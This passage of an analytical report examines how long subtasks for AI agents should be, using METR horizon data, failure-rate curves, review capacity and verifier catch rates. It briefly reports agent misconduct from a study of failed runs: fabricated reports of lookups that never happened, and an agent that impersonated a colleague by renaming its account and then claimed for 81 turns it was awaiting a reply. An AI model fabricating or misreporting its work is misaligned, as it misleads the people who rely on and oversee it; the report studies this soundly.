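Ord compared his curve and METR's logistic curve by eye, plotting both over METR's results for six agents, and found that they fitted about equally well overall. He preferred his because it has one adjustable number instead of two, and he left a formal test to later work. His curve also predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

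The people METR timed didn't fit the model as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the result could come from averaging people of different ability.

### A failure rate that falls

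Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that allows the failure rate to change over time. With *H* for the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/H)^{\kappa}}$$

When κ, called the shape, is 1, the model is the same as the half-life model. Below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and above 1, it rises. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model. Ord puts these estimates at about 0.6, with little change between older and newer models, and at about 0.37 for people. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range for the strongest models as 0.6 to 0.9.

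With a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 4 hours, the agent has a 26% chance of failing in the first hour. If it has not failed in any earlier hour, its chance of failing is 14% in the second hour, 12% in the third and 10% in the fourth. With a constant failure rate, the chance would be 16% in each hour.

A better fit alone didn't persuade Ord, because a curve with an extra adjustable number can't fit worse than the simpler curve it contains. He changed his mind because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A more human-like shape would explain this, but the model's estimated shape was close to that of the others. He thinks the data for any single model may be too noisy to say more.

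Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve and found that they performed similarly, with METR's slightly better. The next table shows why it is hard to tell them apart using success rates near the horizon. All three curves assume a 50% horizon of 4 hours, and METR's has β = 1.

| Task length | Constant rate | Weibull, shape 0.6 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 82% | 89% |
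| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 63% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The two curves with a falling failure rate are close for tasks of four hours or more, where both predict higher success rates than a constant failure rate does. They disagree most about very short tasks. The 99% horizon is about 2.4 minutes on METR's curve and 12 seconds on the Weibull curve. Ord reports a 20-fold gap between the two fits at that level and concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizon with any confidence. This uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to run thousands of tiny steps without a vote or a check.

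### What a falling rate would mean for splitting

Suppose a task of length *L* is divided into *n* equal pieces, each done by a fresh agent, with no checks or handoff losses. All the pieces succeed with probability

$$2^{-(L/H)^{\kappa}\, n^{1-\kappa}}$$

When κ = 1, the number of pieces doesn't affect the result. When κ is below 1, more pieces mean more failures, because each fresh agent repeats the risky early stage. The table applies the formula to a four-hour task and a four-hour horizon. It includes κ = 1.5 to show what happens if the failure rate rises over time.

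| Pieces | Shape 0.6 | Shape 1 | Shape 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 61% |
| 4 | 30% | 50% | 71% |
| 8 | 20% | 50% | 78% |

For work that nobody checks until the end, the shape therefore decides whether to split at all. It matters much less when a person checks every piece and sends failed ones back. In the cost model from earlier, with a four-hour horizon and 15 minutes of fixed overhead, the best sizes are these:

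| Shape | Best length, 3 minutes of checking per hour | Human hours per finished hour | Best length, 18 minutes of checking per hour | Human hours per finished hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.2 hours | 0.22 | 2.1 hours | 0.67 |
| 1 | 3.4 hours | 0.22 | 1.8 hours | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 2.9 hours | 0.21 | 1.8 hours | 0.54 |

With careful checking, the best task length barely depends on the shape. With quick checks, it rises from 3.4 hours to 5.2 if the shape is 0.6 instead of 1 (a constant failure rate), but a researcher who guesses the shape wrong loses little time. She spends about 5% more time than necessary if she uses 3.4 hours when the true shape is 0.6, and about 8% more if she uses 5.2 hours when the rate is constant.

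### Easy tasks survive longer

Ord had already described a weakness of the Weibull fit in a footnote to his 2025 paper. METR compares short tasks with different, longer tasks, and some tasks are riskier per hour than others. The agent fails the risky ones early, so the tasks still running after several hours are mostly the less risky ones. The average failure rate per hour therefore falls even if no single run becomes safer as it goes on.

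OpenAI's figures for its own researchers are ambiguous in the same way. In October, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 46%. A constant failure rate would predict 21% success on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI estimated 35%. For March, a constant failure rate would predict 5%, and OpenAI estimated 13%. Taken at face value, the two pairs of figures imply shape parameters of about 0.44 and 0.47, meaning the failure rate falls even faster than Hamilton found.

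But a mixture of tasks with constant rates can also produce the October figures. Suppose agents finish 83% of one half of the shorter tasks and 9% of the other half, which averages 46%. Doubling the length squares both rates, to 69% and 1%, and the average is 35%. This fully explains the figures only if the gap between the halves is wide. OpenAI's published rates by kind of work run from 25% to 79%, though tasks also differ within each kind. Researchers may also delegate a long task only when it looks suitable for an agent, which would keep the success rate on long tasks higher.

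The argument also works for METR's curve. With β = 1, it is exactly the average of many constant-rate curves:

$$\frac{1}{1+t/h} = \int_0^\infty h e^{-h\lambda}\; e^{-\lambda t}\; d\lambda$$

Here λ is the constant failure rate of one task, and *e*^(−λ*t*) is the agent's chance of finishing that task. The factor *he*^(−*h*λ) describes how common each rate is. When *h* is four hours, the average failure rate among tasks that have not yet failed drops from 0.25 per hour at the start to 0.125 per hour after four hours, even though each task's own rate stays the same.

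Zhao proves that the same is true for every β up to 1, and that no METR or Weibull curve fitted across tasks, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Zhao also simulated an agent whose failure rate was constant within each task but differed between tasks. A Weibull fit to the simulated results gave a shape of 0.53, close to the 0.6 that Ord took as evidence of a falling rate.

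In METR's data, tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the hard ones lower an agent's average success more than the easy ones raise it. Fithian and Drew Nguyen re-analyzed METR's 228 tasks and counted how often repeated runs of the same system on the same task all had the same outcome. They found that 83% of these sets of runs were unanimous, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each outcome had depended only on the task's length and the system's ability.

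If differences between tasks explain the falling rate, the handoff loss is the researcher's only loss from starting a fresh agent. Her best subtask size then depends on the agent's hourly risk of failure on her own project. With quick checks, the best size is about 2 hours if the agent's half-life on the project is 2 hours, and about 5.5 hours if the half-life is 8 hours. The best size varies more between these half-lives than between shapes of 0.6 and 1.5, so she gains more from measuring the agent's success on her own work than from determining the shape.

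### Repeated runs of the same task

METR's data can still provide some evidence about single tasks, because METR runs each one several times. Zhao's method compares two runs of one task with one run of a longer task.

If *R* is the total risk in a task, defined so that one run succeeds with probability *e*^(−*R*), then two independent runs both succeed with probability *e*^(−2*R*). At a constant failure rate, a task twice as long carries twice the risk, so one run of it also succeeds with probability *e*^(−2*R*). If the failure rate falls during the task, the second half of the longer task adds less than *R*, so a task must be more than twice as long to be as hard as two runs of the original. If the rate rises, the task can be less than twice as long.

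This comparison also works on averages over tasks of different difficulty, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Zhao therefore took the share of tasks on which two runs both succeeded, and looked for the task length at which a single run succeeded that often.

When Zhao paired runs launched at different times, that length was 1.2 to 1.35 times the original for the five strongest models in METR's first release of data. All five uncertainty ranges lay entirely below 2, which points to a rising failure rate. In the current suite, the same comparison was possible for five of the ten strongest models, and three of those five had ranges entirely below 2. None of Zhao's main analyses, for any model in either release, gave a range entirely above 2, which would point to a falling rate.

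A calculation by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, also suggests that the failure rate rises as a task goes on. The 50% horizon for four runs all succeeding was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single run. Under the same assumptions, a constant rate would make it four times shorter, and a falling rate would make it more than four times shorter.

The case for a rising rate is still weak. When Zhao kept only the tasks in the current suite for which METR had timed people, none of the ten strongest models had a range entirely below 2. The two releases also share 155 tasks, so they don't count as independent confirmation. Runs that fail together because of a shared fault, such as a broken server, make the failure rate appear to rise, and pairing runs from different times removes only some of this effect. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that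 AI assistants did much of the derivation, coding and drafting, though Zhao personally checked the proofs and results.

The hardest assumption to defend is that a two-hour task behaves like the first half of a four-hour one, because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Zhao points out that a task's difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs, which would also explain the results. In that case, a run may not become riskier as it goes on.

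Anchan and Sen's ledger test did follow single runs step by step, and the failure rate rose as the context filled up. But unlike software work, the task didn't require the agent to explore or recover from errors. A run in an unfamiliar codebase might well be riskiest early on, while the agent works out how the code is organised, and become riskier again once its context is long. The failure rate would then fall before rising, which a single shape parameter can't describe.

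### Splitting below thirty minutes

Ord and METR both use curves in which shorter tasks are always easier, but the flexible curve that Fithian and Nguyen fitted is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. To test it, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a curve fitted to the other four. Their curve did better than METR's approach on all twelve of the measures they used.

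Suppose an agent finishes 95% of tasks in that range, whatever their length. It would then complete one 30-minute piece 95% of the time, but all six 5-minute pieces only 74% of the time. Checking each piece would catch the failures, but with 15 minutes of fixed overhead per piece, the researcher would spend 90 minutes delegating half an hour of work.

When the chance of success *p* is the same at every length, the human time per finished hour is (*c*/*L* + *a*)/*p*. This keeps falling as *L* grows, so the best size can't lie inside the flat range, however small the overhead *c* is. The constant-rate formula put the best size at 4 minutes when software handed out the work in one second per piece. On the flat curve, 30-minute pieces would do at least as well, though the saving would be tiny because the overhead is already so small.

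This is a reason not to cut a 30-minute piece of work into 5-minute ones in the hope of better odds of success. It doesn't apply to steps that take a person a few seconds, such as a single move in the Towers of Hanoi, because difficulty falls again below two minutes.

The paper doesn't discuss splitting tasks, and a 5-minute part of a 30-minute job may be easier than one of METR's stand-alone 5-minute tasks, since somebody has already decided what to do. Most of the improvement in prediction also came from older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the new curve and the old one are almost the same. Fithian and Nguyen suggest that a flat stretch like this one may appear because difficulty there is hard to predict, or because human time is the wrong thing to predict it from.

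### Cutting the same projects at several sizes

Finding out whether one long run is safer or riskier than several short ones requires giving agents the same projects at different sizes. Zhao proposes nested versions of one task, each covering more of it than the last, with repeated runs at every length. Experimenters could also plant errors in some runs to see whether the agents recover.

A version for delegated work would run each of a set of four-hour projects whole, in two pieces and in four pieces, with no checking until the end. If the failure rate falls over a run with a Weibull shape of 0.6, the success rates should be near 50%, 40% and 30% respectively. If the failure rate is constant, all three should be near 50%, and if it rises, the split projects should succeed more often.

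Information lost in handoffs between agents also makes split projects fail more often, which complicates the comparison. To remove this effect, a person can prepare a correct, complete version of the earlier work for each later piece to start from. Any remaining difference then comes from the length of the run. But a practical decision about splitting depends on the total effect, including handoff loss, so the experiment should also include pieces that start from an agent's own notes.

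Detecting a difference between sizes would take more projects than one person has. At the usual statistical standards, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, telling a 50% rate from a 30% rate takes about 90 projects at each size, and telling 50% from 40% takes nearly 400. Running the same projects at every size would reduce these numbers, since each project would serve as its own comparison.

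A large AI company already delegates enough work to compare delegating projects whole with delegating them in pieces. According to Infobae, two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once during peak use. If the company randomly chose which way to delegate each suitable project, its ordinary work would supply most of the data.

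## What checks cost and what they catch

If every hour of work carries the same risk, dividing a project helps only because it lets somebody check the work along the way. Real checks miss some failures, which the formula for the best subtask length doesn't account for.

### The ceiling set by the catch rate

The calculation below is original to this report. Suppose a project of *T* hours is cut into *n* equal pieces, and the agent's 50% horizon is *H* hours. If the failure rate is constant, each attempt at a piece succeeds with probability *p* = 2^(−*T*/(*nH*)). The check passes all good work and catches a failed piece with probability *q*, the catch rate. The agent retries each caught piece with the same probability of success.

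Each attempt can end in three ways. The piece is good and passes, with probability *p*. It is bad and passes anyway, with probability (1−*p*)(1−*q*). Or the check catches it and the agent starts over. The share of good pieces among those that pass is therefore *p* divided by the sum of the first two probabilities, and the whole project is good with probability

$$S = \left(\frac{p}{1 - q(1-p)}\right)^{n}$$

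As the pieces get smaller, each one fails less often but there are more of them, and the check always lets through a share 1−*q* of the failures. The success rate approaches a ceiling:

$$S \to 2^{-\frac{T}{H}(1-q)}$$

If checks catch a fraction *q* of failures, the agent does as well as an unchecked agent with a horizon 1/(1−*q*) times as long. With checks that catch 90% of failures, an agent with a 4-hour horizon does as well as an unchecked agent with a 40-hour horizon, and splitting the project into smaller subtasks can't improve on that. The table applies the formula to a 40-hour project and a 4-hour horizon.

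| Catch rate | 8-hour pieces | 4-hour pieces | 1-hour pieces | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 27% | 39% | 47% | 50% |
| 99% | 86% | 91% | 93% | 93% |

With a 90% catch rate, going from 4-hour to 1-hour pieces raises the chance of success from 39% to 47%, but the researcher has to write four times as many sets of instructions. Keeping the 4-hour pieces and raising the catch rate to 99% increases the chance of success to 91%. Even with 8-hour pieces, a 99% catch rate gives a far higher chance of success than the smallest pieces with a 90% catch rate.

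### What passing the tests leaves undetected

Software has some of the fastest checks, because a test suite can run in minutes, but the tests still miss a good deal. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents wrote for problems in SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark contains 500 real issues from 12 projects, and an agent succeeds if its code passes the project's tests. The maintainers, who didn't know which changes came from people, would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

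Reviewers are inconsistent too. The same maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, and "about half" is the corrected figure.

By a rough estimate from METR's counts, the tests caught about 65% of the unacceptable attempts. Five models made about 475 attempts, of which 265 (56%) passed the tests and 44% failed. After the correction, the maintainers would have merged about 32%, so about 68% were unacceptable. With a catch rate of 65%, the ceiling for the 40-hour project is 9%.

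That estimate understates how well the tests work for most purposes. Many of the rejections were for code quality, such as verbosity or ignoring the project's conventions, which wouldn't ruin the work built on top of it. Tests that catch two-thirds of all unacceptable changes probably catch a larger share of the broken ones. The agents also had a single attempt with no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review.

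The horizon depends heavily on the standard the work has to meet. METR's rough fit gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes on these problems if success means passing the tests, and about 8 minutes if it means satisfying the maintainers.

Tests also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, made up of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, and so at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. METR found only 1 issue in 27 where the tests had rejected a change that the maintainers would accept. OpenAI audited the problems most likely to have bad tests, and METR's issues weren't a random sample, so the true share could be close to either figure.

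Each false alarm requires an extra attempt from the researcher and also makes the accepted work less reliable. If the check rejects a share *r* of good pieces and a share *q* of bad ones, passing it multiplies the odds that a piece is good by (1−*r*)/(1−*q*). With *q* = 0.9 and no false alarms, the odds rise tenfold. If the check also rejects 30% of good work, they rise only sevenfold, and the 40-hour project split into 1-hour pieces succeeds 34% of the time instead of 47%.

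### How much a person can read

Where tests aren't enough, somebody has to read the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer with AI, and the staff reached it ten months later. By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

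| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Pull requests that did get a comment from a person had to queue, and the company kept up by sending fewer changes through that queue. The slowest tenth of these pull requests took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at its peak, and still 73 hours in 2026.

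Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than the same developer's other pull requests of similar size. That time includes waiting, so it can't give the checking cost per hour. Elapsed time is also a poor measure of effort. According to *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), the size of a change correlates only weakly with the time to merge, and more strongly with the number of comments and reviews.

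It isn't clear how many bugs got through the thinner review. The share of pull requests later reverted didn't rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase than a new feature. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, and the data can't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. The revert rate leaves out bugs nobody has noticed yet, and the company may have used AI for its safer changes. The data also come from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new codebases.

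Their data do help estimate a number in the cost formula. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier studies that recommend reviewing at most 200 lines of code an hour. In early 2025, when the company attributed almost none of its code to AI, a developer changed about 5,250 lines a month. Reading that much at 200 lines an hour takes about 26 hours, which is 16% of a full working month, or 23% of the working hours in the 14 days a month when developers were active in the code.

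Careful reading would then take between 9 and 14 minutes per hour of human work, less than the 18 minutes in the earlier tables. At 12 minutes, with a 4-hour horizon and 15 minutes of fixed overhead, the best subtask length is about 2.1 hours. The estimate is crude because engineers spend some of their time on things other than code, and AI code may be longer than a person's.

At the same reading speed, review took too much time to continue as before. By April 2026 each developer at the company was changing about 12,500 lines a month, which would take a colleague 63 hours to read. Reading just the original code of the Bun port would have taken about 2,700 hours.

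Large changes are slower and harder to check. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* collects studies which found that reviewers spot fewer defects in large changes and write less useful comments on them. This drop in review quality could matter more to the choice of subtask size than anything in the ceiling formula. Suppose, for illustration, that the researcher catches 90% of failures in an hour's worth of code but only 70% in four hours' worth. The 40-hour project then succeeds 47% of the time in 1-hour pieces and 7% of the time in 4-hour pieces. With a 90% catch rate at both sizes, the 4-hour figure was 39%.

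People who run many agents may have stopped reading much of the output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted reviews in 2,135 open-source codebases for AI research and development. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, though that gap vanished when the analysis was weighted by contributor. For contributors the paper classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These counts exclude any reading the operators did themselves before submitting the code, which is a delegator's main check.

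### Having a model check the result

Automatic review costs far less than human review. In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system that splits an everyday request into up to six subtasks and carries them out in order. A model then compares the finished product with the original request and repairs any faults. They tested the system on 104 tasks, such as revising a slide deck from web sources, using the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

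The verifier passed 95 of the 104 results on the first attempt. The other nine went to repair, which fixed six. In one of the repaired cases, an error had kept the agent from saving a slide deck, and the verifier detected that the file was missing.

Yet the benchmark's own grader, a stronger check that scores about seven specific points per task, gave full marks to only 58 of the 104 results. So at least 37 of the 95 results that passed verification on the first try had some fault. Even if all nine rejections were right, the verifier caught at most 9 of 46 faulty drafts, or about 20%. Many of the missed faults were presumably small, but five results scored zero and only three failed verification in the end, so at least two of the results that scored zero had passed.

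To find out which parts of the system helped, Zheng's team switched off the splitting and the final check in turn.

| Version | Average score | Minutes per task | Full marks | Zero marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 | 52 | 9 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 54 | 3 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 51 | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 58 | 5 |

The final check alone raised the score as much as splitting alone and added two minutes per task instead of ten, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that it is more worthwhile. But the version with only the final check sent just four tasks to repair, which can't explain seven fewer tasks scoring zero. Some of the gain must come from chance differences between runs, unless the check changed the runs in some other way. The verifier looked only at the finished product, so the experiment can't show what a check after each subtask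 would add.

Checks by a model create work for people too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of developers said they check whether an AI tool's review comments are valid.

### Checkers that share the author's blind spots

Repeating a weak check helps less when the repeated checks miss the same failures, just as shared errors limit voting. If one check catches 80% of failures, the ceiling for the 40-hour project is 25%. Three independent checks of this kind would together catch 99.2% and raise the ceiling to 95%. But if every copy of the model misses half of the failures that one check misses, 10% of failures get through no matter how many copies check, and the ceiling cannot rise above 50%.

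Models do seem to miss their own errors more often than those of other models. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had written the answer itself. At those ratios, a model that catches 80% of other models' wrong answers would catch only 32% to 63% of its own. The results may differ for code.

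A model may miss its own errors partly because it reviews the work in the same conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a study by Tsui of 14 open models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. The models often corrected an error when it appeared as someone else's text but left the same error alone in their own output, with an average failure rate of 64.5%. This suggests starting the review in a fresh session, where the model sees only the finished work.

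*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how much it helps to review work in a fresh session, and whether using a different model helps more. The test used 30 pieces of work, including code modules and tutorials, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Review in a fresh session scored only slightly better than review in the original conversation, and the difference could have been chance. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised that to 56.7%.

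The gain could come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another developer, scored no higher than the same-model reviewer. Song also had to discard one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, and couldn't verify the other same-model runs. The experiment gives moderate support to using a strong model from another developer as the second reviewer. Even the best pair missed more than four errors in ten, so the results don't support relying on either reviewer.

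Asking an agent to check and correct its own work can do harm when most of that work is already right. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that most models judged their own answers correctly 60% to 80% of the time, and that letting them revise on that basis broke more answers than it fixed. To see why, suppose an agent gets 90% of its pieces right, and its self-check flags 70% of the bad pieces but also 30% of the good ones. Of every 100 pieces, it flags 7 bad ones and 27 good ones, so about four in five of the pieces it tries to repair were already correct.

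### Where the errors enter

A check can stop an error only if it happens at the right point and examines the right thing. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the error that caused the failure occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run and became apparent much later. About 42% of these errors were wrong decisions by an agent that had the information it needed. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that never happened.

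Such an error can last. In one run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

The 18% figure would be expected if the tasks were far too hard for the agents. At a constant failure rate, half of the failed runs of a task at the agent's 50% horizon would have gone wrong by 42% of the way through, and on much harder tasks this point comes earlier. The annotators were also looking for the earliest error that led to the failure, which may have lowered the figure. Even so, when errors arise this early, about 43 minutes into a 4-hour piece, checking the plan and the first results can keep most of the run from being wasted.

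Wang's team also judged which safeguards would have both seen the error and been able to stop it.

| Safeguard | Share of the failed runs |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A task contract: goal, limits and acceptance criteria fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the files or websites before acting on them | 43% |
| A rule for stopping runs that have stalled | 40% |
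| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

A language model made these judgements by reading transcripts, and nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place. Tests probably rank low because most of the runs answered questions, so there was nothing to execute. The separate judge could have the blind spots described above if it were the same model.

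The high figure for task contracts is relevant to how much time to spend on instructions. Writing acceptance criteria adds to the fixed time a subtask takes, but the checker can also use them to know what to look for, so ten minutes spent writing them can raise both the agent's success rate and the catch rate. The time per piece falls when many pieces share the criteria, as the files in the Bun port shared one translation guide.

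Catching an error doesn't guarantee that the next attempt will go better. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the faulty belief or plan. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it. All the runs in the sample had failed, so successful rescues couldn't appear. More tellingly, restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, and the agent would have repeated it. A retry with the same instructions would therefore do worse than the cost formula assumes.

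### Placing the cuts

This suggests splitting work at points where a quick, reliable check exists, even if the pieces are uneven. The table compares three ways to delegate 8 hours of work. Like the ceiling calculation, it assumes a 4-hour horizon, 15 minutes of fixed overhead per attempt and 3 minutes of checking per hour.

| Pieces | Catch rate of each check | Chance that the 8 hours are right | Researcher's time |
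|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 2 hours | 50% | 47% | 1.6 hours |
| Two of 4 hours | 98% | 96% | 1.8 hours |
| One of 8 hours | 98% | 94% | 2.5 hours |

Four weak checks take slightly less of her time than two strong ones, but the finished project is more likely to be wrong than right. If the only strong check comes at the end of the eight hours, one long piece is better than four short ones with weak checks, even though the agent needs nearly four attempts on average. If there is another strong check halfway, she should split the work there.

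In the optimiser project, the first such place is where the training codebase compiles with the new optimiser in it and can run its existing tests. A cut before that would hand the next agent half-connected code that nobody can test. Training a small model is a weak check on the optimiser itself, because the scaling bug described earlier would pass it. Setting one coefficient to zero turns many new optimisers into a known one such as Adam, and the two should then give almost identical losses from the same random seed. That doesn't test the new part, so the researcher can also work out a few updates by hand for a model with two weights and have a program compare them with the optimiser's. She writes these tests once, and they run on every retry.

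This is the most valuable check in the project because everything after it depends on the optimiser. It deserves an hour of her time even if the agent finished the optimiser in one attempt.

The ablations are easy to split into subtasks at any point, and a program can do most of the checking. It can confirm that each configuration differs from the baseline in exactly one setting and that every run reached its last training step without a restart. The researcher only has to decide which components to remove.

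She could split the write-up into two subtasks, the tables and the prose. A script can trace every number in a table back to a log file, which also guards against fabricated results. She has to read the prose herself to judge whether the conclusions follow from the numbers, and it is better kept as one subtask because a half-finished argument is no easier to judge than a complete one.

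## How the best size changes as horizons grow

The researcher planned her 40-hour optimiser project around an agent with a 4-hour horizon, and she will probably have a better agent by her next project. At the doubling times METR gives since 2023 and since 2024, a horizon quadruples in six to nine months. Her subtasks should get longer too, but usually not four times as long.

### Why the best size lags behind the horizon

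If a check takes the same time regardless of subtask length, the best length under the cost formula is 1.44 times the 50% horizon, so it grows in proportion to the horizon. If checking time grows with length, the best length approaches √(*cM*/*a*), where *M* is 1.44 times the horizon, so quadrupling the horizon only doubles the best length. The table keeps the fixed time at 15 minutes and varies the horizon.

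| 50% horizon | Best length if only the fixed cost matters | Best length, 3 minutes of checking per hour | Best length, 18 minutes of checking per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5.8 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 8 hours | 11.5 hours | 5.5 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 16 hours | 23.1 hours | 8.5 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 32 hours | 46.2 hours | 12.9 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 64 hours | 92.3 hours | 19.1 hours | 8.4 hours |

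When the horizon quadruples from 4 to 16 hours, the best length grows only 2.5-fold with quick checks and 2.2-fold with careful ones. Longer subtasks spread the fixed 15 minutes over more work, but at four hours per subtask those minutes already come to less than four per hour of work, so there is little left to save. Every failed attempt also wastes the time spent checking it, and that loss keeps growing with length.

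Agents with longer horizons should therefore get tasks they are more likely to complete successfully. With careful checking, the success rate at the best task length is 73% for an agent with a 4-hour horizon, 84% for a 16-hour horizon and 91% for a 64-hour horizon.

The saving in human time also levels off as horizons grow. With careful checking, the 40-hour project takes 24 hours of the researcher's time at a 4-hour horizon, 17 hours at a 16-hour horizon and 14 hours at a 64-hour horizon. Even with an agent that never failed, it would take her 12 hours, because she would still read everything. Someone in her position soon gains more from faster checking than from a better agent.

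If she keeps her old subtask sizes when the horizon reaches 16 hours, she spends 10% more time than necessary with careful checks and 24% more with quick ones. If she quadruples her subtasks along with the horizon, she spends 6% and 8% more, respectively. Making subtasks too large looks like the smaller mistake, but the formula assumes a check that catches everything, and reviewers find fewer defects in large changes. If she relies on reading the code, she should lean towards shorter subtasks.

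When horizons are short, their growth affects whether to delegate more than how much to delegate. The success rates of OpenAI's agents on its researchers' own tasks imply a rough horizon of 51 minutes in March 2026 and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. With careful checking, no subtask length would have saved time in March, but subtasks of about 1.3 hours would have saved a quarter of the time by October.

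### When agents write the instructions and do the checking

Agents can draft instructions for other agents and review their work, so the fixed human time and the checking time can both fall. In the formula, the best length depends on the horizon and on the ratio of these two times, so if both fall by the same factor, the best length stays the same and the human time falls by that factor. The next table shows what happens at a 16-hour horizon when agents take over one job or both.

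| Fixed cost per attempt | Checking per hour of work | Best length | Chance of success | Human minutes per finished hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 minutes | 4.0 hours | 84% | 26 |
| 1 minute | 18 minutes | 1.1 hours | 95% | 20 |
| 15 minutes | 1 minute | 12.6 hours | 58% | 4 |
| 1.5 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 4.0 hours | 84% | 2.6 |

Reducing only the time spent writing instructions shortens the best subtask and saves little time overall, while reducing only the time spent checking triples the best subtask's length and saves most of the delegator's time. Better agents therefore don't have to mean longer subtasks, and a team that automates its instructions first might reasonably cut its work into smaller pieces while horizons are rising.

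As human costs approach zero, the price of running the agent becomes the cost that grows with length. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that this is roughly 3% of what a person would cost for tasks at a model's 50% horizon, and finds that the share hasn't increased as models have improved. Stakenborg's assumptions amounted to about 12%. Even 3% noticeably shortens the best length, because it counts the same in the formula as two minutes of checking per hour. With a 16-hour horizon, 15 minutes of fixed overhead and no time spent checking, the best length falls from 23 hours to about 10.

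Ord points out that if agents' costs grew faster than their horizons, agents would become less competitive with people. METR's trend would then partly reflect heavier spending on computing. Redwood's estimate suggests that costs haven't grown faster than horizons so far.

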